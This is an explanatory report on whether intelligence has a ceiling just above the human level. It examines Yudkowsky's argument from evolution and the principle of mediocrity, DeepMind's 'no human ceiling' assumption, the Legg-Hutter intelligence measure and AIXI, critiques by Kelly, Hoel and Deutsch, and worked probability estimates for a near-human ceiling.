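# Is there a ceiling on intelligence just above the human level? The principle of mediocrity and the argument from evolution

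## The argument and what it claims

The near-human ceiling is the hypothesis that no system, whatever its design, can be much more intelligent than the best human individuals. Someone who believes it can still expect artificial intelligence (AI) to diagnose, calculate and negotiate as well as people do, or even slightly better. The hypothesis does rule out superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds human performance across almost all cognitive tasks. If the hypothesis is true, AI can supply many first-rate minds cheaply but none much more intelligent than the best humans, and any forecast that depends on such a mind is wrong.

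Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human rationality, made a short argument against a ceiling on intelligence just above the human level in a 2007 comment on his own blog post *Science as Attire*.

### The comment and the objection it answers

The post was mostly a complaint about people who treat science as a style of speech. Yudkowsky's main example was the X-Men films, in which the word "mutation" is treated as enough to explain why a woman can throw lightning bolts. Near the end, he described meeting people who would happily discuss an AI less intelligent than humans, or slightly more intelligent, but who called strongly superhuman AI pseudoscience. None of them had a theory of intelligence from which to calculate an upper bound. He thought they rejected the idea because it reminded them of apocalyptic literature, while an AI that ran a small company reminded them of *Wired* magazine.

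A commenter named Gray Area objected that although people might well resist the idea because of their preconceptions, possibly religious ones, believers in a coming "Singularity" (a runaway growth of machine intelligence) might be biased too. Yudkowsky welcomed Gray Area's objections as the right kind, since they came from within a model of the subject, and gave numbered replies to three of them. His first reply was about physics and how fast a brain could run. His joint reply to the second and third contains the argument.

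Yudkowsky published the post on 23 August 2007, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Science as Attire*, a later notice on the forum LessWrong. The comment probably followed within days. In it he also answers a reader called Doug S., whose remark another participant in the thread dates to August 2007.

The argument takes up about two sentences of the comment. Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

1. Evolution made humans out of chimpanzee-like ancestors without apparent difficulty. Yudkowsky put the change at a threefold increase in the brain and a sixfold increase in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead.
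2. A ceiling exactly above the human level would be an arbitrary coincidence. The principle of mediocrity, a rule of thumb that tells people to presume ordinary whatever seems special about themselves until someone shows otherwise, weighs heavily against it.
3. Evolution does not build optimal systems.
4. Human reasoning has known flaws, which Yudkowsky and others were discussing at the time on the blog Overcoming Bias.
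5. Therefore, unless someone has a specific model of cognition that puts a ceiling there, a near-human ceiling is improbable.

(Yudkowsky wrote simply of "chimps". Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor, hence the wording of the first step.)

The first step is the claim that signs of a nearby ceiling are missing. If the ceiling were just above humans, one might expect the last increases in intelligence to have been hard, with each addition to the brain bringing less than the one before. The word "apparent" is an important qualification in this step, because nobody observed those increases. The third and fourth steps concern where humans stand below the ceiling, wherever it is. A single flaw that a designer could remove would prove that there is some room for improvement, but not that there is much. A person cured of every known bias might be only about as capable as a very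 careful person on a good day. These two steps also overlap, since one would expect flaws from a process that does not optimise, so a reader should not count them as fully separate evidence.

Yudkowsky also cited his own model of cognitive science, which already suggested to him that better software alone could go beyond the human level. He called the model too complex to justify in a comment, so readers who have not seen it can give it no weight.

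Yudkowsky also conceded that without a specific model of cognitive science, nobody can disprove a "magical upper bound which lies exactly above human intelligence". He therefore concluded only that such a bound is improbable. His reply to Doug S., who was willing to assign zero probability to falsehoods such as 2 + 2 = 5, explains why he would not go further. Yudkowsky suggested thinking in log odds. A probability *p* has log odds of log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which approaches negative infinity as *p* approaches zero, so no finite amount of counter-evidence could reduce a probability to zero. By the same reasoning, the near-human ceiling keeps some probability, however arbitrary it looks.

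Given this concession, an opponent could defeat the argument by proving that extra thought gains almost nothing beyond the human level on most tasks that anyone cares about, or by finding a physical constraint that holds every possible computer to roughly the performance of a brain. Although the post criticized people for having no model of intelligence, the argument in the comment works without one. It sets a default that anyone with a good theory of intelligence is entitled to reject.

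### Human level, ceiling, plateau, headroom

"Human level" can mean the performance of the median person, the best individual or a large organisation, and the gaps between these are wide. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which set out Google DeepMind's safety plans in April 2025, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, but doesn't specify which humans. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also by researchers at the laboratory, uses AGI for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The technical paper behind the 2025 announcement, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), sets out plans for systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

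A proposed ceiling on intelligence should be compared with the best individuals, because their existence shows that it can't be any lower than their level. But the best mathematician, the best surgeon and the best negotiator are three different people, so a system that equalled each of them at their own work would already be more capable than any human who has ever lived. Genewein and colleagues grant that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably count as a form of superintelligence.

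They set their own threshold for artificial superintelligence (ASI) by comparing it with organisations. An ASI must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because better tools make people more capable. Without a fixed date, one could always say that humans can do whatever an ASI can do, by first building the ASI and then asking it.

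A ceiling is a level of intelligence that no system can exceed, whatever its design. Single tasks have ceilings too. Most children learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no amount of intelligence can improve on perfect play. A plateau is a halt or long slowdown in the progress of one method, and it may come far below any ceiling. Propeller aircraft stopped getting much faster in the 1940s, but other aircraft kept getting faster. Genewein and colleagues think that AI progress under today's methods may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. That would be a plateau, and it would not be evidence of a ceiling.

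Headroom is the distance between the human level and the ceiling on some stated scale. Hardly anyone in this debate claims that it is infinite. Genewein and colleagues describe a formal upper end of the range, a theoretical agent called AIXI, which by definition has the highest possible average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. No computer can run AIXI, and real systems can only approximate it. Both sides can accept that a limit exists and still disagree about how far above humans it lies.

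### Four claims that people run together

People debating superintelligence often conflate four claims: that it is possible, that it is likely, that it is near, and that it would be all-powerful. A person can believe it is possible without accepting any of the other claims, and can accept any of the first three without believing it would be all-powerful.

Superintelligence is possible if there is no ceiling on intelligence just above the human level. Whether it is likely also depends on whether people keep funding the research, whether governments allow it, and whether the available methods plateau first. Shah and colleagues address when it might arrive under a separate assumption from the ceiling. They say they are highly uncertain about timelines, but find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. Genewein and colleagues write that an artificial superintelligence would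 be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and that it is not certain one could cure ageing, upload human brains or restore the climate.

Yudkowsky's premises concern whether intelligence above the human level is possible and how far above it intelligence could go, not when this will happen. Natural selection had millions of years for the step from ape to human, so the apparent ease of that step does not show that engineers will make the next one quickly. The premises also do not imply unlimited power. Showing that intelligence cannot grow forever therefore does not refute them, since the ceiling could still be far above the human level.

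These arguments provide limited evidence about how far intelligence could rise above the human level. Yudkowsky was arguing against a bound *exactly* above human intelligence, where the charge of arbitrariness is strongest. The principle of mediocrity is a much weaker objection to a ceiling well above any individual human but below a system that could outthink a whole research field, because such a ceiling wouldn't make humans special. The argument makes a ceiling in a narrow band just above humans less probable, but it doesn't determine how to distribute that probability among higher positions.

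### Who has taken the position since

In 2011 the writer Luke Muehlhauser put the case in more biological terms in *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book. He wrote that the human capacity for solving problems across many fields is "not a natural plateau" (a ceiling, in this report's terms) for intelligence. He called this level temporary and attributed it to accidents of evolution, such as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal. He also pictured the gap between a village idiot and Einstein as small beside the gap between the idiot and a mouse.

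Most of the chapter lists ways in which a machine could differ from a brain. Its signals could travel faster, and it could carry out long chains of steps in sequence, whereas a brain cannot quickly perform any computation that needs more than about a hundred. It could be as large as a building or a city. It could inspect and edit its own workings, and designers could build it from the start to reason well. The last item has held up badly. Muehlhauser described computable approximations of ideal Bayesian reasoning as already a leading approach to designing artificial agents, but the field turned instead to neural networks that learn from huge quantities of data. The rest of the list shows convincingly that the limits on a human brain are specific to brains. It does not establish how much intelligence each extra unit of speed or size would add, and the amount of room above the human level depends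 on that.

Google DeepMind's position of 2025 has the name "no human ceiling". Shah and colleagues define it as the assumption that advances in AI capabilities will not cease once they reach parity with the most capable human for a given task. They rest it on three claims:

- AI has already shown superhuman performance at several tasks, among them chess, Go and the prediction of protein structures.
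- AI systems are becoming more general, so superhuman performance should spread to more tasks.
- The researchers know of no principled argument that progress will stop at the level of the best humans.

None of these claims relies on evolution. The third is closest to Yudkowsky's reasoning, because it also puts the burden of proof on whoever asserts a limit. Shah and colleagues call their evidence for it "somewhat anecdotal", because it consists of having searched for an argument for a limit and not found one. How strongly that counts against a ceiling depends on how likely the search was to succeed if a ceiling existed. Suppose these researchers would have had an even chance of finding a sound argument for it. Their failure then halves the odds that it exists. If the chance was only one in ten, perhaps because the ceiling is a fact of nature that nobody yet understands, the failure lowers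 the odds by only a tenth. Shah and colleagues also point out that many superhuman systems use methods quite unlike human ones, which makes human limits less likely to apply to them.

The assumption is also weaker than its name suggests. It concerns progress "under the current paradigm (broadly interpreted)" and, strictly read, denies only a plateau at the human level. A ceiling slightly above the best human would be consistent with its wording, since progress would still continue past parity. That is enough for a safety plan, because Shah and colleagues wanted grounds to prepare for systems that human overseers cannot fully check, and they left the novel risks of superintelligence to future work.

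In their report of June 2026, Genewein and colleagues go further. They think a plateau around the human level is unlikely, at least if one counts what whole collectives of AI systems can do together. Their reasons are the theory behind AIXI and a list of advantages that grow with computing power. Digital systems can take in text and process it faster than people, hold far more in working memory and move between machines. People can copy them exactly, memories included, and the copies can share what each has learned.

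The qualifier about collectives is there because systems can be copied. A million copies of a system no brighter than a good engineer could still outperform any engineer, so the judgement might hold even if single minds did have a near-human ceiling. Human organisations already do things that no individual can, such as designing an airliner. If an organisation counts as a system, it already exceeds the near-human ceiling on tasks like that one, and defenders of the ceiling have to restrict it to single minds. They must then explain what makes a mind single when its parts can exchange memories directly.

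Samuel Albanie, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote both Google DeepMind documents, and all the authors were working at a company that builds the systems in question, so the two documents are not independent sources. Neither bases its argument on the step from apes to humans, so their agreement with Yudkowsky's conclusion does not support his first premise.

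## Choosing a scale for intelligence

"Far above the human level" has no meaning without a scale, and people who argue about how much room there is above that level often have different scales in mind. In May 2008, Yudkowsky published a drawing of intelligence as a line that starts with a mouse and extends past Einstein. A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias accepted the order of the points but asked what the units were. The reader wanted to know whether Einstein was 20% smarter than them, three times smarter, or ten times smarter, and each answer would be correct on some scale.

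### From mouse to Einstein

The drawing comes from Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He wrote that people deal only with other people in everyday life, so they imagine a scale with the "village idiot" at the bottom and Einstein at the top. He instead put a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left-hand end of a much longer line, with the two humans almost touching. He reasoned that the two humans have the same brain parts and perhaps a few minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both of theirs. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right.

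Anna Salamon, a commenter, pointed out that the two men could be measuring different things. If the line measures the effort needed to design a mind, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is much larger than any gap among humans, because the genetic differences behind it took far longer to evolve. If the line measures what a mind can accomplish, it is less obvious which gap is larger. Yudkowsky granted this, but replied that a biased enough scale, such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity, can make any gap look enormous. He wanted to measure whatever produces accomplishments, because an Einstein locked in an asylum would accomplish less than his free clone but be just as intelligent.

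Oddly, Hofstadter's placement helps Yudkowsky's wider case. If two nearly identical brains differ hugely in what they can do, then small changes to a brain can bring large gains, and a ceiling just above Einstein becomes harder to believe. This argument holds only if the gap comes from the brains themselves. The commenter bob unwin9 thought Einstein and the village idiot shared most of their automatic abilities, such as picking up a language, and differed much more in conscious reasoning. He attributed part of the difference in reasoning to skills that a culture develops over a long time and its best thinkers practise for hours every day.

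The drawing itself is not evidence that intelligence can go far above the human level. Yudkowsky filled the space to the right of Einstein with examples from science fiction, including a computer the size of Jupiter, and admitted that he was generalising from fiction.

### Test scores and resources

IQ only ranks people against one another, although it looks like a natural unit of intelligence. Testers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 130 means that a person did better than about 98% of the population, not that they can solve 30% more problems. On a normal curve, about one person in eight billion scores above 195, so higher scores would apply to almost nobody. Yudkowsky imagined a virus that killed enough high scorers to shift the whole curve down by one standard deviation. If testers then restandardised the test, the average would return to 100 even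 though the population had become less able.

Another approach is to fix a result and compare the resources needed to reach it. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a neural network that set a record for recognising images in 2012, has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 240 in five years, while accuracy stays the same. Unlike IQ, computation and working hours have a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one task takes a hundred times less than another. Genewein and colleagues also use resources to set their threshold for superintelligence, which amounts to hundreds of thousands of person-years of expert work on one problem.

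This scale fails when one side cannot reach the result at all. Perhaps no number of median people, however long they worked, could prove a theorem that one great mathematician can prove. The scale also counts speed alone, so an exact copy of a person that thought a thousand times faster would score a thousand times higher. The dispute with David Deutsch below is mainly about whether that counts as greater intelligence.

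### The Legg-Hutter score

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define a scale without reference to humans. They compared definitions by psychologists and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their model, an agent takes actions, and an environment returns observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one head, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

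The score adds up the agent's performance over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
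- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
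- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

Legg and Hutter applied the formula to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level. Deep Blue would score very low because it could only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight in the formula. A crude program that only remembers which actions have led to rewards would score higher.

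The theoretical agent AIXI has the top score on this scale by definition, because Legg and Hutter derived the score from the equations behind AIXI. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by simplicity as in the formula. After each observation it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward across the remaining hypotheses. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment.

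Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, analyzed a version of the score in which later rewards count for less. They proved that all scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, since some environments give no reward and others give the full reward whatever the agent does. They also proved that no computable agent reaches AIXI's score, but that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to it. For example, an agent can store AIXI's first *k* moves in a table and act arbitrarily afterwards. If *k* is large enough, the remaining rewards hardly affect the score.

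So a maximum exists, and no computable agent reaches it. There is also no best computable agent, because another is always closer to the maximum. But the proof sets no limit on the size of the table, which could be too large to fit in the universe, so it doesn't show what anyone could build.

The mathematics also does not show where humans fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in very simple environments, but did not know how well they would do in complex ones, because much of the brain specialises in processing input from the human senses. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might compare well with a human. Nobody can calculate the score exactly to settle this, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) explains that even an approximate practical test is not straightforward to build.

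The choice of reference computer is a more serious problem. Switching computers changes any Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant number of bits, but those bits appear in an exponent, so the weights can change enormously. Leike and Hutter showed that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference computer gives that policy almost the highest possible score. It does so by giving nearly all the weight to an environment that permanently ends all reward as soon as the agent departs from the favoured policy. If human behaviour is computable, the same method could place humans just below the maximum. Such a computer would be highly contrived, but researchers have no agreed test for which computers are natural.

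A high average score across all computable environments may also be of little use in ours. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that Google's self-driving car would drive better than AIXI because it starts with a good deal of knowledge about Earth. Genewein and colleagues answer that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data. They accept that a specialised system might still win on a particular set of tasks, but say that AIXI would eventually come out ahead as the set grew broader.

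### One improvement on several scales

Suppose a person who checks documents makes a mistake in 2% of cases, and a machine makes one in 0.02%. The table compares them in four ways. The last two rows assume a job with many steps, the same error rate at each step, independent errors, and no chance to correct mistakes.

| Scale | Person | Machine | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases handled correctly | 98% | 99.98% | 1.02 times as many |
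| Mistakes in 10,000 cases | 200 | 2 | 100 times fewer |
| Chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake | 13% | 98% | about 7 times as high |
| Number of steps with an even chance of no mistake | 34 | 3,465 | about 100 times as many |

On the first scale, the person is already close to the ceiling, because even a perfect machine could score only two percentage points higher. But a perfect machine could also complete a job of any length, while the person could almost never complete one longer than a few hundred steps.

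People can usually check their work, and where they can, the figures exaggerate the difference. Accuracy is the right measure when each case stands alone and mistakes do little harm, while the error rate matters more when one mistake ruins a long piece of work. For a forecast about AI, the most useful measure of headroom is usually the time, money or number of people needed to do a specific, named job. The Legg-Hutter score can't replace this measure because, like accuracy, it has a fixed maximum. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in the score, so a huge difference in computing power can produce only a modest difference in the score.

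### Is intelligence one quantity?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to call one mind more intelligent than another. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, denies this in his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He regards intelligence as a collection of many kinds of thinking, each with its own range. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human can do, and nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus in order of intelligence. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also argues that designers always face trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind will lose to each specialist at its speciality.

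Kelly is right that a single number would hide a lot, but one thing can exceed another in many dimensions at once. A crate that is longer, wider and taller than a shoebox is bigger, however height is weighed against width. Similarly, a system that did better than the best individuals at almost every cognitive task would be a superintelligence, even without a single scale. The objection also undermines Kelly's suggestion that humans might already be at the maximum, because a maximum requires a common measure of minds.

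People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this correlation *g*. Legg and Hutter point out that *g* is compatible with a variety of separate talents. But the correlation is a pattern in human test results, and machines need not follow it. Genewein and colleagues expect that AI systems may be well above humans on some tasks and below them on others.

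The neuroscientist Erik Hoel centred his case on trade-offs in a 2017 essay, later updated on The Intrinsic Perspective. He drew on the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, according to which an algorithm that gains on one class of problems must lose on another. The theorems hold when every possible problem counts equally. Hoel acknowledged that real problems are not like that, and proposed a looser principle by analogy with evolution. He argued that no organism could tolerate more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than other bacteria and also hunt better than a pack of orcas, and that similarly no single brain could play perfect Go, factor huge numbers, tell funny stories and plan world domination. As an example, he cited a study by Julian Togelius in which no game-playing program did well across a whole range of computer games.

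A reader of Hoel's essay replied that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, whatever the theorems imply. Trade-offs become unavoidable only when a design is already so good that any gain in one area requires a loss in another, and humans could be far from that point. The reader added that software can rearrange itself for each task, which an animal's body cannot do. The theorems' result also depends on weighting all problems equally. If some problems count for more than others, as they do in the Legg-Hutter score, one algorithm can have a better average than another.

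Hoel also argued that every human would have a low Legg-Hutter score, because most possible problems are things like picking out two matching pixels on a screen. The number of such problems isn't enough to show this, because the score gives most of the weight to the simplest environments, which Legg and Hutter expected people to manage.

In his update, Hoel accepted that individual AI systems can now do well at many tasks, and he expected human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still thought true superintelligence impossible. But much of his evidence was that the AI systems of 2017 were narrow, and by his own account that has changed. Trade-offs give a good reason to doubt that one compact design could be best at everything, but they do not show that the limits lie near the human level. A near-human ceiling would also have to apply to systems of any design, including a collection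 of specialists with a program that sends each problem to the right one.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, has a theory that would explain why a limit should fall exactly at the human level. Interviewed on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2022, he argued that artificial general intelligences would not be fundamentally more intelligent than people. (He also rejects the principle of mediocrity itself, which is a separate argument.)

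In his view every human being is a "universal explainer", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a critical blog post, explains the comparison with computers behind this idea. Any machine that meets a fairly low standard, called Turing completeness, can run every program that any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory. More complicated machines may be faster, but they cannot compute anything new. If understanding works the same way, humans have already passed the only threshold there is. AI could then differ from us only in speed, memory and knowledge, and people could add speed and memory to their own brains.

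Deutsch's theory is a far better defence of a limit than merely asserting one. Yudkowsky objected that a limit just above the human level would be a coincidence. On Deutsch's theory it would not be, because there is no level of universality above the human one.

Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Deutsch, asked whether a village idiot could create the theory of quantum computing if he wanted to. He cited a literacy survey in which 21–24% of Americans were in the lowest group, who could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch attributes differences between people to the knowledge and explanations they have acquired. He may be right, but if every failure to understand counts as missing knowledge, it's hard to see what evidence could count against his theory.

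Critics have also attacked the comparison with computers. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* argues that Turing-complete computers are not equally capable in practice, and that no physical machine is truly universal, since universality requires unlimited memory. A participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, argued that a brain with finite memory can hold only some theories, so a limit on how much it can hold is also a limit on which ideas it can entertain. Deutsch's defenders can reply that people use pencil and paper. But then, as was noted in the same discussion, the understanding belongs to the person and the paper together, and it is less clear that the brain alone is universal. Another worry raised there is that if there were ideas humans could not think, humans would be badly placed to find out.

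Even if Deutsch is entirely right, a mind that differed from the best human only by running a thousand times faster would get through forty years of thinking in about two weeks. Some of its work would have to wait for experiments, which faster thinking can't speed up. But it would far exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, so it would be a superintelligence in the sense used here, whether or not it differed from us in kind. Kelly, a skeptic of superhuman AI, himself points out in discussing universal computation that real machines never have infinite time or memory, and that time can be a matter of life or death.

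A large enough advantage over humans in speed and memory would therefore refute the claim that there is a ceiling just above the human level. Adding hardware to human brains doesn't rescue the claim, because a person far more capable than today's best individuals would also refute it. Deutsch could still claim that humans would be able to understand whatever such a mind discovered. But if the discovery were a proof with a trillion steps, a person who checked one step every second without sleeping would need about 32,000 years to finish.

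## Turning the principle of mediocrity into a probability

Yudkowsky wrote that the principle of mediocrity "weighs heavily" against a ceiling just above the human level, but he didn't give a probability. Estimating one requires first deciding what the principle means, because people use the name for two ideas and only one of them supports his argument.

### From other civilisations to the Berlin Wall

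The principle comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In 1961 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner was writing about signals from other civilisations, but ours was the only one he knew anything about. His basic assumption was that whatever looks peculiar to us is really "one out of many and is probably average". In a later interview with the magazine Cosmic Search, he said that this assumption has the best chance of being right, but that "we have not the slightest idea of how wrong it is". With a single case, that case is the best available guess at the average, but nobody can estimate the size of the error.

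The philosopher André Kukla put the principle in terms of sampling in his book *Extraterrestrials* (2009). An item drawn at random from several categories is more likely to come from the largest category than from any one of the smaller ones. Cowie (2025), in *Optimism in the Search for Extraterrestrial Life?*, explains the idea with a bag of marbles. If you draw a red marble from a bag whose contents you don't know, you have some reason to think that red is the most common colour. Cowie says it is a bad argument to treat Earth as a random draw from all planets and conclude that planets with intelligent life are common. By the same reasoning, shoelaces should be widespread in the galaxy, because Earth has them too. The draw also wasn't random, since nobody could have found themselves on a planet without life.

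The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied a version of the principle to time. Gott (1993) argued that an observer is probably somewhere ordinary, because there are few special places and many ordinary ones. If the moment at which you see something is also ordinary, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in that thing's lifetime. It then has a 50% chance of falling in the middle half, in which case the thing will last for another one-third to three times its present age. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. His rule gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2 years 8 months and 24 years more, and it fell 20 years later. His paper, *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, used a 95% version of the rule to give the human species a total lifetime of between 0.2 million and 8 million years.

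One correct prediction about the Berlin Wall proves little, but Gott later reported a larger test. He took the 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper appeared and checked how much longer each stayed in office. The 95% rule had succeeded for 94.55% of them, with one case still open. The date had nothing to do with their careers, so it was close to a random moment in each leader's time in office. The rule does much worse when the observer already knows how long such things last. For a one-day-old baby, it gives a 97.5% chance of death within 39 days. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) concluded that the rule has no universal predictive power.

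### Typicality and coincidence

Von Hoerner, Kukla and Gott all assume that we are typical of some class, whether of civilisations, planets or moments. "Principle of mediocrity" is also used for another idea, that one shouldn't assume a coincidence without a cause.

The Moon provides an example of a coincidence with a cause and of one apparently without. It turns on its axis in exactly the time it takes to go round the Earth, which is why we always see the same side. An exact match would be very improbable by chance, and this one arose because the Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's spin until the two periods agreed. The Moon also looks almost the same size as the Sun, because the Sun is about 400 times wider and about 400 times farther away. As far as anyone knows, that match has no cause. Unexplained coincidences therefore do happen, but it would have been unwise to expect this one before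 looking.

Yudkowsky's argument relies on the rule about coincidences. The ceiling depends on physics and on how hard problems are, while the human level depends on the history of one group of primates. Unless something connects the two, a near match would be a coincidence. This reasoning doesn't require humans to be average in any way, and it would work just as well if they were the most intelligent beings in the galaxy.

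Typicality is a poor basis for the argument anyway. Humans are the most capable animals on Earth at most cognitive tasks, and a near-human ceiling concerns the best individual humans, who are atypical even among humans. In *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, Smolin argues that we are typical or atypical depending on what we compare ourselves with, which makes the principle of mediocrity too ambiguous to be useful. The rule about coincidences avoids this problem because it compares two quantities and doesn't need a class of beings to compare us with.

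von Hoerner himself came close to the second idea when he called it presumptuous to treat our present state of mind as the final goal of evolution. However, he was suggesting that our interest in science and technology might pass, and he wasn't discussing minds more intelligent than ours.

### Putting numbers on it

Let *M* be the maximum possible intelligence and *h* the level of the best human individuals, both on a scale with a true zero. A ceiling within 10% of the human level means *M* is at most 1.1*h*. A looser version of the hypothesis allows *M* to be as high as 2*h*.

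Suppose first that *h* is a uniform draw between 0 and *M*, as Gott assumed for the age of the Berlin Wall. Then *M* is at most 1.1*h* only if *h* falls in the top eleventh of the range, which happens with probability 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. *M* is at most 2*h* if *h* falls in the top half, which happens with probability 50%.

Now suppose instead that *M*/*h* lies between 1 and a million and that its logarithm is uniformly distributed, so each of the six orders of magnitude is equally likely. A factor of 1.1 is 0.041 of an order of magnitude, so the chance of a ceiling within that factor of *h* is 0.041/6, or about 0.7%. A factor of 2 is 0.301 of an order of magnitude, which gives about 5%.

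| Assumption | *M* at most 1.1*h* | *M* at most 2*h* | *M* above 1,000*h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* is a uniform draw between 0 and *M* | 9% | 50% | 0.1% |
| log(*M*/*h*) is uniform over 6 orders of magnitude | 0.7% | 5% | 50% |
| log(*M*/*h*) is uniform over 12 orders of magnitude | 0.3% | 2.5% | 75% |

All three rows make a ceiling within 10% of the human level improbable, but they differ greatly in how much room they leave above that. Gott's 95% rule, applied to intelligence instead of time, would put the ceiling between 1.03 and 40 times the human level. Someone who trusted that result could reject a ceiling just above Einstein and still think a machine a thousand times better was almost impossible.

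The first two rows are more closely related than they look. Spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude gives *M* a density proportional to 1/*M*. If *h* is also a random draw between 0 and *M*, the density at any particular value of *h* is 1/*M*, because a higher ceiling spreads the draw over a longer range. By Bayes' theorem, one multiplies the two together. The result is proportional to 1/*M*², and the share of it that lies between *h* and 1.1*h* is

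∫ (*h*/*M*²) d*M* = 1 − 1/1.1 ≈ 9%.

(The limit of a million makes no visible difference here.) So the 9% comes from the same prior as the 0.7%, plus the assumption that humans are a random draw. That assumption makes a near-human ceiling about thirteen times more probable, so defending Yudkowsky by saying that humans are typical weakens his case.

### Why the answer depends on the scale

Suppose two researchers agree on every fact about minds, but one uses a score and the other uses the square of that score. A ceiling 1.1 times as high as the human level on the first scale is 1.21 times as high on the second. If the first researcher treats *h* as a uniform draw, the chance of a ceiling at least that close is 9%. If the second treats the squared score as a uniform draw, the chance is 1 − 1/1.21, or 17%. They assign different probabilities to the same state of the world, though neither has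 made an arithmetic mistake.

Philosophers have known about this problem for a long time. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008) discusses a version by the mathematician Richard von Mises, in which a glass holds a mixture of water and wine. We know only that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. If every value of that ratio is equally likely, the chance that the glass holds more wine than water is 1/3. But the ratio of wine to water also lies between 1/2 and 2, and if every value of this second ratio is equally likely, the chance is 2/3.

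A logarithmic spread treats water and wine alike and gives 1/2. It also gives the two researchers the same answer, provided that they convert the range along with everything else. Six orders of magnitude on the first scale become twelve on the second, 1.1 becomes 1.21, and the chance remains 0.7%. This is a good reason to prefer the logarithmic spread to the uniform draw when nobody knows which power of a score is the natural one. It doesn't prove that the logarithmic spread is correct, since Norton notes that other distributions also treat water and wine alike.

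The logarithmic spread still gives different probabilities under some changes of scale. Measured by accuracy, the document checker from the earlier comparison is within about 2% of the ceiling because percentages stop at 100, yet a machine could make a hundredth as many mistakes. We have to specify what *h* measures before we can ask how likely a ceiling within 1.1*h* is.

The probability also depends on the range chosen. Six orders of magnitude is only an illustration, and doubling it to twelve would halve the chance of a near-human ceiling. With a hundred orders of magnitude the chance would be 0.04%, and with no upper limit it would fall to zero. An advocate could therefore make a near-human ceiling look as unlikely as they liked by imagining greater minds. Only evidence about what physical systems can do could justify choosing one range over another.

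### What if something puts the ceiling near us?

All these figures assume that nothing connects the ceiling to the human level. Suppose that you give a 10% chance to the hypothesis that some cause does connect them and places the ceiling within 1.1*h*. Otherwise you use the six orders of magnitude. The total is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.007 ≈ 10.6%.

Almost all of the total probability comes from the possibility of a cause that puts the ceiling near the human level. Widening the range to twelve orders of magnitude lowers the total only to 10.3%, so the argument about the range hardly matters. But lowering the credence in a cause from 10% to 1% reduces the total to 1.7%. If there were a ceiling within 1.1*h*, the original figures would give odds of about 16 to 1 that a cause had put it there, just as a cause explains the Moon's spin.

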